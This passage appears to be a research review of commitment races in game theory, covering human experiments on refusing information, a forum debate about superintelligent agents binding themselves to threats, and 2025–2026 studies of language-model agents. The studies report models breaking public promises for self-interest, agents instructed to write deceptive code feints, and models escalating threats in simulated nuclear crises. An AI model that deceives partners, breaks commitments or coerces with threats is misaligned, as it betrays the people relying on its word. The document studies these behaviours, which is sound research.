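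Bs learned only gradually to refuse to look. Fewer than 40 per cent refused in the first round, and more than 85 per cent refused at the end. They were more likely to refuse if refusing had earlier paid them well. In the treatments where looking was the better choice, most Bs looked from the start. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier report on the experiment, attributes the difference to a belief that information is good, which people bring from everyday decisions and have to unlearn.

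The slow start may also reflect how many steps of reasoning it takes to refuse to look on purpose. Poulsen and Roos didn't measure depth of reasoning, so the following level-k calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a level-0 player looks or doesn't look with equal probability and makes any demand from 0 to 100 at random. A level-1 B expects about 50 points from looking and about 25 from not looking, so it looks. A level-1 A asks for about 50 whatever B has done, so a level-2 B gains nothing by refusing to look. A level-2 A asks for 99 if B has looked and about 50 if B hasn't, so a level-3 B is the first to refuse on purpose. Deliberate commitment in Chicken takes one step fewer with the original level 0.

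A cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps predicts that 30 per cent of players will refuse, with 19 per cent at level 3 or above and 11 per cent at level 0 who refuse by chance. In the first round, nearly 40 per cent refused. The rise to more than 85 per cent has a simpler explanation, since a player who notices that not looking earns 46 and looking earns 31 needn't reason about A.

### Not knowing the game, and not knowing who gets hurt

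In most later experiments on chosen ignorance, the hidden information was something other than a rival's move. In Kandel, Mugerman and Winter's *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025), pairs of participants saw two games and knew that they would play one of them. Each could find out for free which game it was, and before play began, each learned whether the other had chosen to find out. The experimenters varied whether the players' interests conflicted in both games, aligned in both, or conflicted in one and aligned in the other. They report that participants understood that having information can be harmful when someone else knows you have it, and that giving it up can lead the other player to cooperate more. Participants' choices matched the predictions for rational players.

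Conrads and Irlenbusch studied a take-it-or-leave-it bargain in which the proposer picked one of two offers. One offer always paid the proposer more. Chance determined whether that offer was also better for the responder, and the responder always knew the outcome. Proposers did better when they didn't know it. They still tended to benefit from ignorance when they could choose it, most of all if the responder couldn't be sure that it was deliberate.

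That last result qualifies Schelling's advice. A follower who wants to be safe from commitments has to make the rival aware that it can't see them, but it doesn't have to reveal that it chose not to. A radio that broke in the fall works as well as one broken on purpose and causes less offence. The comparison is loose, because these proposers' ignorance excused an unfair offer and did not protect anyone from a threat.

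### The argument that knowing less wins

The forum debate about commitment races applies the same idea to agents that can predict each other. A critic of Kokotajlo's post objected that commitments use up future options, so an agent that could truly bind itself would be far more hesitant to commit than people are. On this view, the race depends on knowledge rather than speed, because agents that foresee more lose less by committing and will usually beat agents that foresee less.

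Kokotajlo accepted that knowledge matters but denied that more of it always means more power. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about its rival commits to going to war unless the rival accepts a plan that favours the agent. A rival that knows enough to predict this and prefers yielding to war will yield. In Chicken, the ignorant agent would get 4 and the better-informed one 1. The argument works only if the rival is informed as well as willing to yield, because two agents that both commit in ignorance crash.

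If knowledge can weaken an agent's bargaining position, the agent might reasonably avoid working out what a rival will do, for fear of discovering a commitment that it would then give in to. One side of the debate regards this as a basic trade-off. On this view, an agent that always makes the best reply to what it learns gives up bargaining power, and no way of making decisions avoids the trade-off for every possible set of starting beliefs, though many practical improvements may exist.

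The other side answers that the problem is how an agent responds to a commitment, not that it knows about it, since learning that the other driver can't turn doesn't force anyone to swerve. They propose that the drivers first try to agree on something like a coin toss over who goes straight, worth 2.5 each on average. If a driver finds that the rival has bound itself instead, it goes straight often enough to bring the rival's average below 2.5. The rival gets 4 whenever the follower swerves, so the follower has to go straight more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Its own average then falls below 0.625, compared with 1 for simply yielding, so the policy is worthwhile only if rivals predict it before they bind themselves. The sceptics reply that a rival might respond with a rule of its own, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, which is how Kokotajlo's two AIs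 end up at war.

Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful about populations of agents. Bullying works against consequentialists, but he expects that evolution, culture or training will have given realistic agents defences against exploitation. A bully among such agents wastes resources, gets into fights and may find the others ganging up on it. He also suggests that an agent could delay thinking about possible exploiters until it has a better theory of bargaining, which is a mild form of refusing to look. A critic pointed out that these defences deter only bullies that respond to incentives, and that some bullies will have committed to ignoring them, for the same reason that the defenders made their own commitments. Kokotajlo agreed that a defended agent could still be harmed, though nobody would benefit, and that too many such bullies could make the defence do more harm than good. He expects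 things to go fairly well but still counts the problem among his top priorities.

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, makes the boldest case for not looking at a rival's commitments before making one's own. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people.) The post concerns superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that learn of each other's commitments only by simulating each other. It argues that nobody has to hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes, commit itself, and only then simulate the other side. A threat therefore always arrives too late to affect the agent's commitment.

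Agents that commit without knowing each other's commitments may make incompatible claims, and the post proposes a rule to limit the damage. Two agents divide a pie, and each commits to a share. If the claims add up to more than the whole pie, each agent destroys whatever the other holds above 100 per cent minus the agent's own claim, plus half a point for every point by which the agent's own share falls short of that claim. If both claim 51 per cent, the rounds of punishment leave each with 47. For equal claims of d per cent, the rule leaves each with 200 − 3d, so the total loss is three times the overlap. Two claims of 55 leave 35 each, and the two claims of 60 in DiGiovanni's example would leave 20 each. The rule therefore depends on the agents guessing each other's claims to within a few points, which the post's author trusts superintelligences to do.

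The author's confidence in the solution fell within days. An update of 13 April put the chance that it works at 75 per cent, since an agent deciding what to commit to might imagine its rival accurately by accident. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give way to any rival that bound itself before that rival could know of the exception. This would save the agent from pointless fights without encouraging rivals to bind themselves, since the exception excludes any rival that acted on it. But a rival that binds itself without knowing that doing so wins would then win. The level-0 player in the commitment game, which profits from binding itself at random, is such a rival. The author still thinks the rule about overlaps could stop a small clash from becoming a disaster.

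### Whether shallow reasoners are safe

The payoffs in Chicken show when an agent that can't follow a threat is safe from threats. The table assumes that a rival who knows a driver isn't looking can predict what that driver will do, and that a rival who doesn't know this commits to going straight. The payoff of the driver who isn't looking comes first.

| | Rival knows before it commits | Rival does not know |
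|---|---|---|
| Driver who doesn't look goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver who doesn't look swerves | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

A driver who looks and yields gets 1. A driver who doesn't look does better only by going straight, and only if the rival knows in time. If the chance of that is k, this driver gets 4k on average, so not looking is better when k is above one quarter. Someone who takes this gamble has to be confident that the rival has got the message, as Schelling pointed out about the soldiers.

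A level-1 driver who knows that rivals may have committed, but can't see whether this one has, swerves. This driver is in the bottom row and loses to any rival that goes straight. A level-1 driver who has never thought of commitments goes straight and is in the top row, where the outcome depends on what the rival knows.

Unyielding drivers who are hard to recognise deter rivals only when they are very common. A rival that expects to be the follower does better by binding itself as long as fewer than three quarters of drivers refuse to yield. If half the drivers go straight without looking and can't be told apart from the rest, such rivals still bind themselves, and they crash whenever they meet one of these drivers. Kokotajlo's hope that well-defended populations will make bullying a losing strategy is more plausible where a crash is much worse, because fewer unyielding drivers are then enough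 to deter rivals.

Rivals can most easily recognise a driver who chose not to look, because it can black out its windscreen in full view. A driver who simply missed the commitment doesn't know it missed anything, so it gives no warning, and the rival may go on assuming that it saw. A driver who can't grasp commitments may get a reputation for it, but only after rivals have committed and crashed. In the demand game, refusing to look took three steps of reasoning, and a player capable of that could also have understood the commitment.

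## How language-model agents treat rivals' commitments

Zhang and Sarkar's tests showed that some language models can work out long chains of reasoning about a rival when told how far the rival reasons. This doesn't establish whether models notice a rival's commitment, believe it and give way to it, or whether they make commitments themselves to influence others. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 partly address these questions. Most of the commitments in them are announcements that the speaker can drop without penalty, so the results are better evidence about honesty and belief than about yielding.

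### Promises dropped without warning

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models share a limited supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each model had its own projects, hidden from its partner, that needed particular mixes of resources. The two exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, which the researchers call an overdraw, both models got nothing for that round. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played one another and copies of themselves in 720 games of four rounds each.

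Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the transcripts and marked the rounds in which a player abandoned an agreement. A round counted if a player publicly stated what it would take, do or avoid, and then placed a materially different order without first withdrawing or renegotiating the statement. The partner did not have to accept the statement, but it had to be specific enough that the partner could plausibly rely on it. Under this rule, "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" is a commitment and "I might take wood" is not. On 40 rounds that people also marked, Gemini's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

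Gemini identified abandoned agreements in 492 of the 2,880 rounds, or 17.1 per cent. They occurred in 41.7 per cent of overdrawn rounds, but only 7.4 per cent of rounds where the pair reached the best joint result. These figures imply that about 38 per cent of rounds with an abandoned agreement ended in an overdraw, compared with about 11 per cent of other rounds.

The researchers read the transcripts and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model that had proposed a split worked out a new order from scratch, and its private notes did not mention the proposal. At other times the partner accepted a plan, and the proposer then went back to an order that was more rewarding for itself. The first pattern looks more like forgetting than bluffing. Arguments about commitment races rest on the assumption that agents know what they have committed to, but these models sometimes seemed to lose track in conversations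 of at most ten messages.

The coding rule doesn't show whether the partner relied on the promise. Neither does an overdraw, because a model that orders more than it said it would can exceed the supply even if its partner ignored the promise. There is better evidence that models rely on each other's messages in general. In the games where goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk avoided an overdraw in 69.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 21.8 per cent for pairs that could not. This difference is hard to explain unless the models adjusted their orders to what they had been told. To find out whether a particular broken promise misled anyone, a researcher could search the partner's private notes, which Yao and colleagues recorded, for signs that it had planned around the promise.

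Giving the models more information hardly reduced how often they abandoned agreements. In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, Yao and colleagues showed each model the other's projects before the conversation began. The share of rounds in which the models held incompatible beliefs about the task fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent, and overdraws fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. In a smaller trial with Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, asking each model to think about the other's likely strategy before ordering reduced the share of rounds with the best joint result from 20.7 to 16.3 per cent. The researchers propose "commitment scaffolds" to make a model's final order more consistent with what it has said, but have not yet tested any.

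The models rarely tried to coerce each other. Gemini found threatening language in 68 rounds, or 2.4 per cent.

### The same model honest in one game and not in another

The negotiating models could say anything, which makes it hard to tell a broken promise from a muddled one. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure, in which five agents each wrote a private plan, took turns announcing an action to the group, and chose their real actions after seeing all the announcements. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, with 20 runs of ten rounds for each combination of game and group.

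How often each model broke its announcements varied by game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, but broke 61.9 per cent of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Llama broke between 10.2 and 98.6 per cent, depending on the game. Where models broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the deviation more than 90 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that these plans are also generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

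Agents can break their announcements without acting selfishly. In the Diner's Dilemma, people who split a restaurant bill are tempted to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements and Llama broke 98.4 per cent. The GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00 each, while the Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. A rival can therefore infer from a high rate of broken announcements that they are unreliable, but not what the agent will do instead.

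After each round, the agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. The ratings roughly followed how often the agents had kept their announcements, at least in the Claude and GPT-5.2 groups. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6 per cent in the second, and their average trust rose from 1.00 to 2.92. GPT-5.2's agents kept breaking theirs, and their trust stayed at about 1.0 to 1.2.

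Of the six games, the Volunteer's Dilemma is the most like Chicken, since each agent wants somebody else to give way and all do badly if nobody does. GPT-5.2 broke 10 per cent of its announcements in the first round of this game and between 33 and 38 per cent by the fifth. Few of these deviations appeared in its private plans. Shi and colleagues think that GPT-5.2 learned to let others volunteer as they showed themselves willing to do so. If so, it believed the others' announcements and took advantage of them, as a driver in Chicken might go straight after the other driver announces a swerve.

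In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which commits the speaker to nothing. A model that treats an announcement as binding will yield to a bluff. Repeated play did not correct this mismatch, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted from the first round through the tenth.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses one-shot games in which the researchers assign the announcements, so every model faces the same temptations. It concludes, in its subtitle, that models "easily break public promises for self-interest". This design isolates the decision to break a promise, but it can't show whether a model would choose a promise to influence someone, which is the step that matters for a race.

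### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models in conflicts closer to those that worry writers on commitment races. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, a model declared an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and then chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the following turn.

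A signal about the current turn arrived too late to change the rival's reply on that turn, though a conditional threat could still affect later turns. Because none of the options let a model bind itself, a threat could work only through the reputation of the model that made it, and the models' reputations differed.

| | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Rated "highly credible" by opponents |
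|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

Opponents gave the lowest rating to Gemini, whose signals were the least reliable. They coped less well with Claude, which departed from its signals more selectively. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had declared. The simulation showed each model its rival's last five signals and actions, yet Payne reports that Claude's opponents did not adapt. In simpler games, Riemer and colleagues saw the same gap between knowing a partner's habits and acting on them.

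Models seldom backed down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which include alerts and displays as well as the use of weapons. They did so 18 per cent of the time once a side had used tactical nuclear weapons or gone further. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side in any of the 21 games. In Chicken, a driver who expects to be the follower gains by committing only if rivals yield more than a quarter of the time.

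The rules of the simulation probably account for some of this. The side that acts more aggressively gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that falls five points behind loses the game. Backing down could easily be worse than fighting on, whereas in Chicken backing down is always the better reply to a rival who is certain to go straight. A model that refused to back down may therefore have fully believed the threat. Payne found that the few threats that worked came from a side that had already shown it would follow through.

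Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, but their game ran for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One such game per model is too few to separate the effect of credibility from that of the models' other habits.

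GPT-5.2's record shows how a reputation can mislead. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, usually because it showed restraint, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted that it would only threaten one. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which one of the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the change entirely to the deadline.

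Payne presents the models' reasoning about each other as spontaneous, but his procedure required them to assess the opponent's credibility and predict its next move before choosing. He also told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, which may explain some of the talk about the advantages of seeming irrational. The tournament therefore shows that these models can reason about threats when prompted to, but not whether they would do so otherwise.

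### Chicken, contracts and instructions to yield

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from known AI risks, 379 of which have the structure of Chicken. In the basic version, both sides choose at once, without any commitment. The models' choices produced the highest possible combined payoff in 77 per cent of the Chicken cases on average, ranging from 36 per cent for Qwen3 8B to 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

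The benchmark also includes five changes to the rules, among them commitment devices. In one condition, a legal contract binds the rival, which is close to the follower's problem in a commitment race. But the scoring makes it hard to tell whether a model understood that its rival was bound. In many of the Chicken scenarios, the combined payoff is the same whether both sides swerve or only one does. If the contract holds the rival to swerving, the selfish reply is to go straight, but swerving and going straight both get full marks. If it holds the rival to going straight, swerving gets full marks. A researcher would need to look at which reply the model chose and whether it changed when the contract was removed. Cobben and colleagues found that the rule changes improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent across the six types of game, and that mediation worked best.

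Some agents yield because their instructions tell them to. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses prompts that tell a model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to empty or trivial ones. The threats to ignore include a protester's threat to stop watering his houseplants unless a manufacturer ends a product line, and a rude customer's threat to destroy his meal unless a restaurant owner gives him 10,000 dollars. An agent with this prompt might reliably yield to a binding commitment, but that would show how well it follows instructions.

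The instructions also tell the agent not to consider other agents' values and preferences. This puts the agent in the position of a level-1 follower, which yields to a rival whose car has no steering wheel but ignores a fine the rival would pay for swerving.

### Reading a rival's program

A software agent can commit itself by handing its decision to a program and letting the rival read the code. This commitment is unusual because it is visible and binding but can still be hard to understand. A driver who sees that the other car has no steering wheel knows what it will do, but a rival reading source code has to work out what the program will do, and no general method can do this for every possible program.

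The difficulty is greatest when each program depends on the other. Suppose two drivers each submit a program that simulates the other's and plays the best reply. Neither program finishes, because each simulation starts another. A programmer can solve this by limiting the number of nested simulations and assuming a default move at the deepest level. The program is then a level-k player, with the default move as level 0 and each layer of simulation adding one step of reasoning.

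Game theorists call a contest between programs an open-source game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round to cooperate or defect. A player always gets more in a given round by defecting than by cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. It still scored 84.2 per cent after the researchers removed comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Most other models did much better when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2 to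 79.7 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

These scores are high enough to be useful, since a level-1 driver in the Chicken game with a noisy signal acts on any signal that is right more than two thirds of the time. But the test question doesn't cover how the program responds to being exploited, which is what a rival most needs to know. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, gets the same label in the test as a program that always cooperates, because both cooperate throughout against a cooperative partner. With the payoffs from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, a reader would earn the following over ten rounds.

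| Reader's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 32 | 32 |
| Defect throughout | 14 | 50 |

A reader that knows only the label can't tell whether defecting in every round would earn 50 or 14. Tit-for-tat is committed to retaliating, and to recognise that commitment a model has to work out what the program would do in situations that may not arise.

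Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 agents write programs for each other. The agents played ten stages, writing a new program for each, and the researchers repeated this ten times for every pairing. An agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own, and its program received the opponent's current code when it ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped.

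The agents responded to the code they read. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9 per cent of the programs written after the first stage had no link to the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Only the agents told to deceive made much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead its reader, and they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

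Each program bound its agent for only one stage, after which the agent could write a new one. The Prisoner's Dilemma also gives no advantage to an agent that binds itself to one move, because the other player does best by defecting whatever that move is. To be useful, a program has to make its behaviour depend on the other player, as tit-for-tat does. So the experiment is evidence that a model can recognise and use conditional commitments, but it has little bearing on whether a model would hurry to commit first. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that the training data probably contained many of the well-known strategies, and that agents outside the laboratory may not see a rival's full code.

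### Letting the environment enforce a plan

Agents would not have to judge one another's commitments if their environment enforced them. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, using small agents that learn by trial and error rather than language models. In each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone declines, each agent chooses its own action freely.

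In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the program games, two agents that both propose to cooperate get 3 each if they commit. If either refuses, neither is bound, and both defect and get 1 each, so both commit. If one agent proposes to defect while the other proposes to cooperate, the plan would give the first 5 and the second 0, so the second refuses and gets 1 instead. Neither agent has to judge whether a promise is sincere or read the other's code. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under these rules, and that no other equilibrium is better for both agents.

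The agents still have to learn which proposals others will accept. Ordinary trial-and-error learners treat the other agents as part of the environment. Zhu and colleagues instead let each agent calculate how a small change in its own proposal would change the others' decisions to commit, and adjust the proposal in the direction that raises its long-run reward. This lets the agent anticipate a rival's reply, which is the last step in the argument for a commitment race. When agents can't inspect one another's decision-making, each estimates how the others decide. Zhu and colleagues report that their agents earned more and learned faster than several alternatives, including agents that could pay each other to cooperate.

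The same rules would change Chicken. If a plan has one driver go straight and the other swerve, the second driver gets 1. That driver would do better to refuse and play ordinary Chicken, which is worth 4/3 on average in the mixed equilibrium, so the plan fails. If both propose to swerve, each gets 2 and has reason to accept. Being first has no advantage because no driver can bind itself alone. But a level-1 driver assumes its rival moves at random, so it expects to get 2 by refusing and going straight. It therefore sees no benefit in the plan, and two such drivers may refuse it and crash. As with the Boomerang protocol, the system also stops working if an agent can bind itself outside it.

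### The leader's side of the race

None of these experiments let a language model visibly give up one of its own options before playing Chicken against a rival. The announcements in the negotiation and the simulated crises were not binding, and the contracts in GT-HarmBench are part of the scenario the model receives. It is therefore unknown whether the models tested would commit in order to make a rival give way.

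A Chicken game with a commitment stage could test whether a language model commits in order to influence its rival. The researcher would tell the model that its rival goes straight unless it sees a commitment, and vary only whether the rival can see one. Binding itself to go straight gives the model 4 if the rival can see the commitment and 0 if it can't, while waiting and swerving gives it 1 either way. A model that commits to influence its rival should bind itself only when the rival can see. One that does so equally often in both conditions is either repeating a familiar pattern or choosing carelessly, and changing the game's names and payoffs would help to tell these apart. Replacing the binding commitment with a fine, and putting the model in the follower's place, would show whether its choices depend on the rival's incentives or only on its own payoffs.

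Whether agents notice commitments is also largely untested. Shi and colleagues' agents received every announcement directly, and Payne's received a list of the rival's past signals with the mismatches marked. An agent at work might have to find a single sentence about a commitment in a long, unorganised record. The dropped promises in the resource game suggest that a model could miss such a sentence even when it wrote the sentence itself, though Yao and colleagues did not test the largest models available.

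The results also apply only to the models tested. Payne expects newer versions to replace them quickly and perhaps to behave differently. The same GPT-5.2 model lost every open-ended game but won most games with a deadline.
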